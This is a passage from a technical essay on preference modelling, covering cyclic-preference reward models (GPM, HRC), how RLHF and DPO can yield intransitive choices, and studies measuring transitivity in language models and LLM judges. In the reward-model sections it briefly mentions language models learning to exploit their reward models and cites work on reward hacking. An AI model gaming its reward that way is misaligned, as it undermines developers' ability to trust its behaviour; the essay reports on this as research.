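*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* identifies a weakness in the GPM. With two numbers per response, the GPM can't represent a cycle of three responses together with a fourth, D, that beats all three. D beats only the responses within half a turn of it in one direction, but the three in the cycle have to be spread all the way around the circle.

Four numbers per response are enough to represent a cycle among three responses and a fourth response, D, that beats all three. The first pair of numbers can represent the cycle, with both of D's numbers set to zero. In the second pair, the three cyclic responses have the same vector, so they tie with each other, and D's vector is a quarter-turn clockwise from theirs, so D beats them all.

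The paper's theorem also says that, however many numbers the vectors contain, there is a cycle for which no response can beat every member. The proof uses a cycle whose vectors are evenly spaced around a circle in every pair of numbers. D's advantage over each response then follows a sine wave around the circle, so D must lose to at least one of them if the cycle has enough responses. But the proof keeps the cycle's vectors fixed. Vectors that use only the first pair of numbers, with larger values there, can produce the same preference rates and leave the second pair free to represent D's advantage. The proof therefore shows that a GPM might learn vectors that rule out D, but not that it has to. The claim could still hold for more complicated cycles whose rates need every available number.

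The paper's solution is the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC), which adds an ordinary score to the GPM's product:

$$s_{ij}=(r_i-r_j)+\mathbf v_i^{\top}W\mathbf v_j,$$

where $W$ is the matrix that computes the skew-symmetric product. Both parts come from the same network, so the HRC costs about as much to run as a reward model. The vectors have length 1, so with equal weights on the two parts the product stays between −1 and 1. If D's score is three points higher than those of the cyclic responses, its log-odds against each of them are at least 2, a preference of 88% or more.

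This resembles the split into a transitive and a cyclic part described earlier, but the HRC doesn't fully separate the two. The product is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero. In one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), so the product also ranked responses to some extent.

The test of the HRC used cycles built from UltraFeedback in the same way, plus a fourth response that beat the other three. Of the six pairs for each prompt, three involve the dominant response and three form the cycle. For the HRC and a GPM with four numbers, accuracy first rose from 50% to about 75% as they learned to recognize the dominant response, then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. The HRC finished the first stage faster and ended with higher accuracy. A GPM with two numbers never learned the cycle, as the theorem predicts. A single score could get at most five of the six pairs right,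 or 83%.

### Results on standard benchmarks

In both papers, the researchers also trained their models on about 80,000 ordinary comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a model prefers the better of two responses. Each result in the table is the best they got across the vector lengths they tried.

| Base model | Tested by | Bradley-Terry | GPM | HRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
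| Gemma-2B-it | Zhang and colleagues | 74.9% | 82.3% | – |
| Gemma-2B-it | *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* | 79.8% | 81.0% | 82.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Zhang and colleagues | 90.6% | 91.9% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* | 90.5% | 91.1% | 92.0% |

Zhang and colleagues reported a gain of 7.4 points over a Bradley-Terry model on Gemma, but other researchers who trained the same kinds of model found a gain of only 1.2. Most of the difference arose because the second group's Bradley-Terry model scored almost five points higher.

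On RewardBench 2, a harder test in which the model usually must pick the one correct response out of four, the HRC scored 57.6% with Gemma, 1.2 points above the best GPM and 1.7 above Bradley-Terry. With Llama it scored 71.0%, 0.85 points above Bradley-Terry and slightly further above the GPM.

Other changes to the model had effects of a similar size. For the Llama version with longer vectors, removing the weights that depend on the prompt raised the average from 70.7% to 71.0%, and letting the vectors have any length raised it to 71.3%, higher than any of the complete models. The researchers also point to the HRC's results on questions with several equally good answers. The published percentages match a set of 102 questions, so the HRC leads the best GPM by one question with either base model.

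These benchmarks can't show whether a model has learned cycles. RewardBench has one good and one bad response for each prompt, too few for a cycle. When one response out of four is correct, a model that gives each response a single score can be right on every prompt by scoring the correct response highest. The vectors may have helped simply by making the network more flexible or easier to train.

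Neither paper directly tests whether a GPM or HRC can predict cycles in human preferences. Such a test would need prompts for which many people have judged every pair among three responses and whose preference rates form a cycle. Researchers could then check whether the model predicts the cycle from other people's judgments or, better still, from judgments on other prompts.

### Training language models with them

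Zhang and colleagues also propose a training method, General Preference Optimization (GPO). It works like the self-play methods described earlier but rewards a response for its average log-odds of beating the current policy instead of its average win rate. This changes the target policy. In the worked example, C's share rises from 67% to 73%, and A and B get 13.5% each. B would beat that policy 52% of the time, so GPO doesn't guarantee a win rate of at least half.

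A Llama model with 8 billion parameters was trained using GPO and SPPO, each with large and small versions of the GPM and the Bradley-Terry model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, training with the GPM produced higher raw win rates than training with Bradley-Terry in all four comparisons, but also longer responses. With win rates corrected for length, Bradley-Terry was ahead in all four after the third and final round, by 1.4 to 4.5 points.

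*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* reports better results from its own method, Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization (DSPPO), which is SPPO with a preference model that changes from round to round. In round $t$, it uses

$$s_t=\Big(1+\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt t}\Big)s_T+\Big(1-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt t}\Big)s_C,$$

where $s_T$ is the difference between the HRC's scores and $s_C$ is its cyclic part. The researchers chose $\lambda=1$, so that the language model learns general quality first and finer distinctions later. The table shows win rates after three rounds, with the AlpacaEval figures corrected for length. The column headings give the base model of the preference model.

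| Preference model and method | AlpacaEval 2.0, Gemma | Arena-Hard, Gemma | AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama | Arena-Hard, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.1% | 29.9% | 33.1% | 29.9% |
| Bradley-Terry, SPPO | 40.1% | 40.9% | 40.6% | 43.7% |
| GPM, SPPO | 40.3% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 41.2% |
| HRC, SPPO | 43.0% | 43.6% | 40.6% | 44.6% |
| HRC, DSPPO | 44.8% | 46.8% | 41.9% | 44.7% |

With the Gemma preference models, the full method beat Bradley-Terry by about five or six points. With the Llama preference models, which are far more accurate on RewardBench 2, it led by only about one point. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, the language model scored 7.86 out of 10 after training with the full method and the Llama preference model, down from 8.07 before training. Accuracy on a benchmark doesn't reliably predict how well a preference model works in training. *Scaling Laws for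 Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that the judge with the highest accuracy on a fixed test wasn't necessarily the best one to train with.

DSPPO's gains are weak evidence that cycles matter, because DSPPO uses less of the cyclic part than ordinary SPPO does. With $\lambda=1$, the first round omits that part entirely. The experiments with the Llama preference model also included other values of $\lambda$.

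| λ | Weight of the cyclic part in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | AlpacaEval 2.0 after round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2, 1.71, 1.58 | 38.7% |
| 0 (ordinary SPPO) | 1, 1, 1 | 40.6% |
| 1 | 0, 0.29, 0.42 | 41.9% |
| 2 | −1, −0.41, −0.15 | 40.2% |

In the bottom row, the cyclic part has a negative weight in every round, so it pushes the policy the wrong way. The trained model still came within half a point of the one trained with the cyclic part intact. If the cyclic part carried important information about people's preferences, reversing it should have done more damage. But the weights of the two parts always add up to 2, so the scores had more weight in that run, which may have made up for some of the loss. Training with the cyclic part switched off in every round would be a cleaner test.

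### What developers use

The full recipes for the leading closed models are unpublished, so the evidence comes from other developers. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a comparator that writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, then scores each one's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and indicates which is better and by how much. NVIDIA chose this design because such models generalize better than Bradley-Terry models and are harder for the language model to exploit, not in order to represent cycles.

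During training, the language model writes 16 responses to each prompt. Comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons, which NVIDIA considered too many, so it arranges the responses in a ring and compares each one only with its two neighbours, which takes 16. Each response comes first in one comparison and second in the other, which offsets any bias towards a position. Its reward is the average of its two helpfulness scores, with adjustments for length. The direct judgment of which response is better affects the reward only when the two responses being compared have the same helpfulness score.

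This turns the comparator's output back into one number per response. Suppose the comparator always gives A, B and C a helpfulness score of 4, but prefers A to B, B to C and C to A equally strongly. The tie-breaker adds as much to a response's score for a win as it subtracts for a loss, so all three end up with a reward of 4. As with a Bradley-Terry model, the balanced cycle has no effect on the policy. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) compares every pair of responses but combines the results in the same way.

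*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a deployed chatbot system, trains a reward model and a comparator from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Only the reward model's scores guide the reinforcement learning. Evaluation uses both models, and the comparator makes it easier to notice when the language model has learned to exploit the reward model.

Single scores also have practical advantages. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) points out that developers can use an individual image's score to set a minimum quality or filter a dataset, and that reinforcement learning can use the score without comparing the image to another.

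## Why a transitive reward need not produce a transitive chooser

A reward model that gives each response a single score ranks the responses to any one prompt transitively. But "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?" are three different prompts, so this doesn't rule out a language model choosing A over B, B over C and C over A.

### A reward that teaches a cycle

Suppose the only possible responses to each prompt are the names of its two options. The reward model assigns 1 to answering A on the first prompt, B on the second and C on the third, and 0 to the other answer on each prompt. The reference policy gives each answer half the time, and β = 0.5. The closed-form policy then makes the rewarded answer $e^{1/0.5}\approx7.4$ times as likely as the other.

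| Prompt | Rewards | Annotators who prefer the rewarded answer | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | A 1, B 0 | 73% | A 88%, B 12% |
| B or C? | B 1, C 0 | 73% | B 88%, C 12% |
| C or A? | C 1, A 0 | 73% | C 88%, A 12% |

This reward ranks the responses to each prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model fits the annotators' choices exactly. The trained policy still chooses in a cycle, and DPO has the same optimum on the same comparisons. If a researcher asks each of the three questions once, the answers form a cycle about 69% of the time, compared with 25% if coin flips decided the answers.

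The example is possible because a reward, $r(x,y)$, depends on the prompt as well as the response. Answering A to "A or B?" and answering A to "C or A?" are different inputs, so they can have different scores. Scores for different prompts have no common scale, so the scores of 1 and 0 for A don't contradict each other. Rafailov and colleagues proved that adding any function of the prompt to a reward changes neither the preferences it predicts nor the optimal policy, a result that *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) restates.

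Rewards like this could have several causes. A slight bias towards the first option would be enough, because all three prompts name the rewarded answer first. Asking each question in both orders would expose that bias.

Annotators might also have good reasons for a cycle. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) retells an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A friend offers you two desserts and will eat the one you leave. You take a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. Offered both apples, you politely take the small one. Annotators who value good manners could all agree with these three choices.

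Disagreement among annotators can have the same effect. The Condorcet cycle described earlier has three equal groups of annotators. If the options are responses to one prompt, the reward model gives them equal scores and training changes nothing. If annotators instead judge the answers to the three choice questions, two-thirds of them favour A on the first, B on the second and C on the third. The gap in scores on each prompt is 0.69, and at β = 0.5 the optimal policy sides with the majority 80% of the time, so training makes the cycle stronger than it was among the annotators.

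Theoretical work can hide this difference by leaving out prompts. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) omit them from most of their analysis because including them would complicate the discussion without adding insight. That is reasonable for studying how adding a third response affects the choice between two. But without prompts in the notation, "the reward is transitive" and "the model's choices are transitive" look like the same statement.

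The example above shows only that intransitive choices are possible. The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues for a stronger claim in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, that a next-word predictor prompted to choose between actions is guaranteed to have intransitive preferences, which others could exploit for money. But a next-word predictor could also give every option a fixed value and choose according to the differences between those values. Its choices on these prompts would then satisfy even strong stochastic transitivity. So the guarantee needs some premise beyond the model assigning probabilities to words.

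### Whether A is the same option each time

Mamou discusses a similar problem with transitivity from John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991), in which a man called Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. Maurice can deny that this is a cycle, because staying home would make him look like a coward if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. If these are two different options, his preferences have a consistent order, from most to least preferred: home (instead of Rome), Rome, mountaineering, home (instead of mountaineering).

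Broome worries that if we may always describe an option by what it was chosen over, no set of choices between pairs can violate transitivity, and the requirement becomes empty. A reward model's input includes the question, and therefore the alternative, so the model can score the same option differently depending on what it is compared with. This is how a transitive reward could produce the cycle above.

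Broome proposed that we either treat two options as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other, or require people to be indifferent between them when it doesn't. James Dreier suggested asking Maurice about the finer options directly. Mamou objects that Maurice's answers are neither necessary nor sufficient to show that his choices are rational. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* concludes that the main attempts to solve the problem fall short.

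Someone testing a language model for transitivity can avoid most misleading cycles by deciding in advance what counts as the same option. The alternative on offer can matter when the model chooses a dessert at a friend's house, so a cycle there would be weak evidence of inconsistency, but it can't matter when the model ranks cities by population. The test also has to allow for randomness. *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (2023) shows that when choices are random, a large class of models with nontransitive preferences produces the same behaviour as a model of transitive random choice.

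### Why log-probabilities always give a ranking

Researchers can also rank a model's responses without asking it to choose between them. They sort several responses to one prompt by the log-probability the model gives each one, or by DPO's implicit reward. Either method always gives a transitive order because it sorts numbers.

This is true of every language model, including one with random weights. Before DPO starts, the policy and the reference policy are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and all the responses tie, which also counts as a transitive order. Finding a transitive order after training therefore can't show that the training produced it. The policy in the first table passes this check on all three prompts but still chooses in a cycle.

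Showing that a policy is optimal for some reward also doesn't show that its choices are transitive. If a policy gives some probability to every response the reference policy can give, we can define the reward as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and the closed-form solution for that reward is that same policy. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse and colleagues proved a related result, that in any environment every policy is optimal under some reward function.

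In an online debate about whether advanced AI systems would have coherent preferences, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent. Rohin Shah replied that any behaviour can be described as maximizing the expected value of some utility function, and Richard Ngo broadly agreed in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* answers that behaviour isn't coherent just because an observer can describe it that way, since coherence also depends on the agent's internal preferences. Both sides of this debate count against using log-probabilities to test whether a language model's preferences are transitive, because a reading that comes out transitive whatever the model does provides no evidence about those preferences.

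The implicit reward still indicates other things, such as which response the training favoured. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) treats it as a reward model that DPO provides without separate training. But the implicit reward may not match what the model picks when asked. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained Mistral-7B with DPO for three rounds, using the model's own judgments as labels. After each round, they compared the model's implicit reward with its verdicts as an LLM judge.

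| Round | Disagreement on pairs used in training | Disagreement on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 49.5% |
| 2 | 48.6% | 50.3% |
| 3 | 48.3% | 52.5% |

After ordinary DPO, this small model's stated choices disagreed with its implicit ranking about half the time, as often as they would by chance. The researchers suspect that the model's judging had not improved as much as intended, and that a larger model might do better. They increased agreement by adding a loss term that penalizes disagreement.

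### How one ordering could carry across prompts

The three-prompt example shows that training can teach a cycle, but not that it usually does. A typical comparison, like the one about the email to a professor, doesn't ask the model to choose between options, so the model's answer to "A or B?" depends on how it generalizes.

In the best case for the claim, the network computes a value for each option that doesn't depend on the alternative, and training rewards the answer with the higher value. If the reference policy gives both options equal probability, the log-odds of choosing A over B would then be $(u_A-u_B)/\beta$, where $u$ is the option's value. This is a Bradley-Terry model across prompts, so the choices would be transitive.

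A real reference policy already favors some options over others. By the closed-form solution, training adds the reward gap divided by β to the reference policy's log-odds. If each option has a single reward value, the added term is purely transitive and leaves the cyclic part of those log-odds unchanged. Suppose the reference policy chooses in a cycle, picking the winner of each pair 73% of the time, and β = 0.5.

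| Choice | Reference policy | After training with values 0.2, 0.1, 0 | After training with values 1, 0.5, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73% | 77% | 88% |
| B over C | 73% | 77% | 88% |
| C over A | 73% | 65% | 27% |

At the optimum, a consistent reward can outweigh a cycle but never removes it. Small differences in value leave the cycle in place. Larger ones produce the order A, B, C, but A beats C only 73% of the time, less often than strong stochastic transitivity requires.

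The labels could help if they come from scores. In the self-rewarding setup above, the model scores each response separately and the higher score wins, so the labels for one prompt are always consistent. To make the labels consistent across prompts, a developer would have to score A, B and C once and use those scores for all three questions. A judge that scored the answers to each question separately could still reward a cycle.

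Whether networks learn one value per option is partly an empirical question, and some evidence suggests they do. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on comparisons between neighbours in a ranking of seven images. The networks then ordered unseen pairs correctly more often than chance, and did better when the images were further apart in the ranking. In *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task*, Kay and colleagues (2024) also found networks that generalized perfectly despite having no obvious transitive structure before training.

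Geerts and colleagues got a different result when the ranking changed with every example and the network had to read it from its input. When the network was trained only on pairs of neighbouring items, it learned to find the matching pair and copy the answer, and it could not order pairs from the middle of the ranking. Training on more distant pairs fixed this, as did first training the network on linear regression. A language model stores what it learns from preference training in its weights, which favours transitive choices. But a question about unfamiliar options described in the prompt may be closer to the setting where this network failed.

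In these experiments the training data were consistent. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, study what happens when they include a cycle. They analyse a simplified network, which learns to compare items $j$ and $k$ using

$$f(j,k)=r_j-r_k+t_{jk}.$$

The network picks $j$ over $k$ if $f$ is positive. The ranks $r$ are shared across all pairs, so on their own they can only produce a transitive order. The term $t_{jk}$ works like a lookup table for individual pairs, so it can store a cycle. For pairs absent from training, $t_{jk}$ is zero and the choices follow the ranks.

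Their main task has nine items. Each beats the next, and item 6 also beats item 4, so items 4, 5 and 6 form a cycle. A network with only shared ranks can't learn the cycle and gives the three items equal ranks, much as a Bradley-Terry fit does with a balanced cycle. A network with only the lookup table learns every training pair but can't generalize. A network with both, and no limit on its weights, learns every training pair, including the cycle.

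With a strong penalty on large weights, the simplified network still picks 6 over 4, but it now also picks 5 over 4 and 6 over 5. The cycle has become the order 6, 5, 4, which contradicts two of the three comparisons the network learned from. However, if the training data consist only of a cycle, with no ranked items around it, the network learns the cycle no matter how strong the penalty is.

Cheng and Lippl fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models of up to 4 billion parameters on made-up rankings of sports teams and poker hands. The models generalized transitively when the rankings contained no cycle. When there was a cycle, they still did better than chance on unseen pairs if both items were on the same side of it. Their accuracy on pairs within the cycle, and on pairs from opposite sides of it, varied widely and sometimes fell below 50%. So fine-tuned language models seem to learn both shared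 ranks and individual exceptions. However, the models judged which team or hand would probably win, and they may treat their own preferences differently.

### Whether training rewards consistency

Another argument for carry-over is that incoherent preferences leave a system worse off, so the processes that shape it would tend to remove them. Someone with a preference cycle could, for example, pay a little each time to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B, and end up with the original option and less money. AI Impacts lists three ways incoherence might be removed: the system might reform its own preferences, its designers or training might favour coherence, or coherent systems might outcompete the others.

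Training on separate prompts doesn't penalize a cycle in this way. In the first table, a model that always followed the order A, B, C would miss the reward on "C or A?", so removing the cycle would lower its score. Training would push towards consistency if one task involved a series of such trades and the reward depended on the final result. Reinforcement learning on long tasks might include cases like this, but they would push towards consistency only in the kinds of choices those tasks contain.

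Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded behaviour, rather than giving the trained system a utility function to adopt. Rewarding a robot for picking up rubbish, for instance, might strengthen its routines for recognizing and seeking rubbish. If this is right, a consistent reward could still leave a model with many separate habits. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* similarly suggests that learned values are influences that depend on context, though it calls this low-confidence speculation. The three-prompt example doesn't depend on either view, because there the model maximizes its objective exactly and still chooses in a cycle.

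### How pooled feedback could leave several orderings

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* predicts the opposite of the best case. Language models learn from text by millions of people with incompatible values, then from the feedback of many annotators. The paper suggests that a model therefore resembles a "parliament of thoughts", in which several orderings coexist and each answer comes from one of them. The combined choices can then form a cycle, as with the three groups of annotators. The paper offers this as a description of the model's behaviour, not its internal mechanism.

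Part of this idea is testable, because the rates in a cycle produced by a mixture of rankings cannot add up to more than 200%. The rates in the first table's cycle add up to 264%, so a cycle that strong would have to come from something specific to each question, such as a bias towards the first option, a politeness rule or a memorized exception.

Pooling can also fail to preserve the separate orderings. If annotators judge the choice questions themselves and the reference policy favors neither option, the optimal policy's log-odds are the annotators' log-odds divided by β. At β = 0.1, a 60% majority becomes a 98% preference. If the majorities are transitive, the trained choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and the minority's ordering nearly disappears. If the majorities form a cycle, the trained model's choices can form a stronger cycle than any mixture of its annotators' rankings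 could produce, as with the three groups, whose 67% majorities became 80% at β = 0.5.

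## How transitive the choices of trained models are

When a model chooses between A and B, B and C, and A and C in separate prompts, there are eight possible combinations of answers. Two of these are cycles, so a model that answered at random would form a cycle 25% of the time.

With many options, at most about 25% of triples can form a cycle. In a triple without a cycle, one option beats the other two. An option that beats $w$ others does this in $w(w-1)/2$ triples, so adding up that number over all the options counts the triples without a cycle. The sum is smallest when every option wins about half its comparisons, and even then about three-quarters of the triples contain no cycle. A cycle rate near 25% on a large set therefore means that no option wins much more often than any other.

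### Few cycles among varied outcomes

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as the model receiving a kayak, the model receiving $500,000, global poverty falling by 10%, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked 18 open and five commercial chat models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments, they asked each question ten times, with the outcomes in both orders.

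They then picked random sets of three outcomes and calculated how likely each model's choices were to form a cycle. This probability fell steeply as models scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. In the largest models it was below 1%.

That is far below 25%, but it is easier to achieve than it sounds because the outcomes are so varied. Suppose a model has a ranking of all 500 outcomes but flips a coin whenever two of them are within 42 places of each other. It would decide 16% of all pairs by coin flip. Three outcomes could form a cycle only if the middle one were within 42 places of both the others, which is true of only 4% of triples. A quarter of those would form a cycle, so the overall rate would be just under 1%. A figure this low is good evidence that a model has a broad order of preference, but little evidence about its preferences between outcomes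 of similar value.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure on seven newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, using four sets of 136 to 168 outcomes. Three sets described saving the lives of some number of people of a given religion, people of a given country, or animals of a given species. The fourth contained political policies. For each model and set, they fitted one ranking to most of the choices and used it to predict the rest.

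| Outcomes | Average accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| Religions | 98.6% |
| Animals | 93.7% |
| Countries | 93.4% |
| Policies | 92.1% |

The overall average was 94.4%, and the lowest result for any model and set was 88.9%. Guessing would give 50%.

They report that the models also passed transitivity checks, but predictive accuracy measures transitivity only indirectly. Every cycle includes at least one choice that goes against the ranking, and every triple has three choices. If a ranking gets 5.6% of choices wrong, up to 17% of triples could therefore be cyclic. The rate would be about 5% if the errors were spread at random, and lower if they fell mostly on near-ties, which seems likely.

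The number of lives saved also made many of these choices easy. When two outcomes involved the same religion, species or country, the models almost always preferred the one that saved more lives. The set of policies, the only set without a number of lives to compare, had the lowest accuracy.

### Portfolios and gambles

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of risk). The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. For open models, the researchers could read the strength of each preference from the scores the network gave to the letters "A" and "B". They asked every question with the portfolios in both orders and averaged the results.

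The test scored a triple only if the first two choices formed a chain, such as A over B and B over C. The model passed if it also chose A over C. Random answers would pass 50% of the time.

Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 4.6 Sonnet passed every time. Seven other models passed between 95.7% and 99.4% of the time. Claude 4.5 Haiku passed only 85.7% of the time, which Buchanan and Foster overlook when they describe 95.7% as the bottom of the range. Haiku's score may rest on few triples, since 85.7% is six out of seven and they shortened some of the tests on commercial models to save money.

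The 14.3% failure rate from this method can't be compared with the cycle rates above, because the method leaves out most transitive triples. If three options have a clear ranking and are labeled A, B and C at random, they form a chain only when B ranks in the middle, which happens a third of the time, while options in a cycle form a chain however they are labeled. If the labels in this study were arbitrary, Haiku's result would correspond to cycles in about 5% of all triples, and the next-worst model's result to cycles in about 1.5%.

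Portfolios like these also make consistent choices unusually easy. Each has just two numbers, and a simple formula that rewards return and penalizes risk explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open models' preferences. Scoring every option with the same formula and choosing the higher score produces transitive choices.

Tversky's gambles should be harder, since he designed them to lead people into cyclic preferences. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) reports 60,000 choices by ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on his gambles and two later sets, with the chances and prizes written in six formats. The researchers tested these choices against weak stochastic transitivity and against the triangle inequalities, which hold if a chooser switches among consistent rankings. They counted a violation when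 the evidence against either condition was at least about three to one. In 600 tests they found 11 violations, all in models fine-tuned for chat.

A model can pass without ranking the gambles, though. If it picks each gamble half the time, its rates satisfy the triangle inequality, since 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is well below 1. A model that always picks the first gamble it sees also passes, because Song and colleagues pooled the two orders, so it picks each gamble in a pair 50% of the time. The small number of violations therefore rules out strong, stable cycles in most of these models, but some of them may have had little or no preference between the gambles.

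### Violations of strong stochastic transitivity

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tests the stricter standard, strong stochastic transitivity, by measuring how far preferences fall short of it on average over all triples. In the earlier example with rates of 60%, 70% and 55%, the shortfall is 15 points, because the standard requires the last rate to be at least 70%.

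Seven open models each judged four sets of 50 items. They picked the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two American cities and the longer-lived of two radioactive isotopes. In the fourth task, based on the Moral Machine online experiment, they chose which of two people a runaway car should hit. The prompts used four wordings, showed each pair in both orders and labelled the options with random letters.

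Some shortfall will always appear by chance because the measured rates are inexact. To estimate how much, the researchers ranked the items by average win rate and fitted a curve that predicts how often one item beats another from the difference between their averages. They then simulated 1,000 sets of choices from this curve. The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones, both overall and within each combination of wording and order, so mixing different prompts could not have caused the result.

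The table gives the typical excess over chance in percentage points. The number in brackets is the paper's estimate of how many separate rankings a model switches among, adjusted for how often the model uses each one. Two rankings used equally count as 2.0, and a 90–10 split counts as 1.4.

| Model | Jokes | Moral dilemmas | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.2 (2.0) | 2.6 (3.9) | 1.7 (2.2) | 1.9 (2.0) |
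| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 2.4 (1.6*) | 7.8 (4.9) | 1.7 (3.0) | 2.1 (4.1) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.8 (1.0) | 8.6 (1.9) | 2.4 (1.0) | 4.1 (1.0) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.1 (3.1) | 3.3 (1.0) | 1.1 (1.0) | 3.1 (1.0) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.8 (3.5*) | 9.2 (2.4) | 6.3 (4.9) | 7.7 (1.0) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.8 (1.9) | 3.9 (2.8*) | 3.0 (3.0) | 5.5 (4.5) |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.7 (1.0) | 8.6 (2.9) | 0.02 (1.1) | – (3.0*) |

(An asterisk marks an estimate from a fit that did not settle properly.)

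In most cases, the paper's proposed mixture of rankings predicted new pairs at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. But a mixture doesn't explain every result in the table. The fitted mixture has only one ranking for OLMo on half-lives, where OLMo has the largest shortfall, and only one for Gemma 4 on moral dilemmas, where the excess is 3.3 points. The fit also allowed at most five rankings, so estimates of 4.9 are close to the limit. The models with those estimates may use more than five, or the extra rankings may be fitting inconsistencies of another kind.

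Questions about city populations have correct answers, so competing values can't explain the violations there. DeepSeek-R1 seems confused about particular cities. Denver is the 19th largest US city, but it comes third in two of the model's rankings and 41st in its main one. Nearly 14% of the triples that include Denver violate strong stochastic transitivity, compared with an average of 5.7%. Some violations in the moral dilemmas may also reflect confusion about particular items.

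### Cycles in LLM judges

An LLM judge makes a different kind of choice, since it compares responses to a prompt and has some standard of quality to apply. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) studied two judges on AlpacaEval in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. For each instruction, each judge compared three models' responses in pairs. It saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the two preferences. The table shows how often the results were intransitive.

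| Abilities of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| All clearly different | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Best clearly ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Top two close, worst clearly behind | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than the 25% expected from random answers. On more than 96% of the instructions, it reversed at least one verdict when the order of the responses was swapped. GPT-4-Turbo's rates are similar to the 4.7% that Jahan and colleagues found when GPT-4o judged long answers.

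Order was only one cause of the cycles, since some verdicts formed cycles even on instructions where GPT-4-Turbo gave the same verdicts in both orders. Asking it to reason step by step before answering made it less sensitive to order but produced more cycles. Letting it declare ties also produced more cycles and made it more sensitive to order. A checklist of criteria helped slightly.

AlpacaEval ranks models by how often a judge model prefers their answers to those of a fixed opponent, the baseline. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models 20 times, using each model in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank every time. But when the researchers averaged the judge's preferences over all the instructions, they found no cycles among the 20 models.

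It may seem odd that rankings can change so much without any cycles. Suppose X beats Y more than half the time. If strong stochastic transitivity holds, X must do at least as well as Y against every possible baseline Z:

- If Y beats or ties with Z, then X, Y, Z is the order of the three, and X must beat Z at least as often as Y does.
- If Z beats Y but X beats or ties with Z, then X obviously does better against Z.
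- If Z beats both, then Z, X, Y is the order, and Z must beat Y at least as often as it beats X.

If we knew the win rates exactly, two models could change places in the ranking only through a violation of strong stochastic transitivity or a tie. With a limited number of instructions, chance can also swap models that are nearly equal. Xu and colleagues give an example in which the results depart slightly from the Bradley-Terry model's predictions. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would also beat Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

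Their solution is to compare every model with every other and fit Bradley-Terry scores to the results. This ranks the models by their average win rate, so the order doesn't depend on any single opponent. The ranking's correlation with people's votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, rose from 95.0% to 96.4%.

### Why few cycles and many violations are compatible

Mazeika and colleagues represent a model's preferences with a Thurstone model, which works like the psychological story behind Bradley-Terry but uses normally distributed errors. Each time a chooser considers an option $x$, its value is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_x$ and standard deviation $\sigma_x$, and the chooser picks the option with the higher value. This gives

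$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

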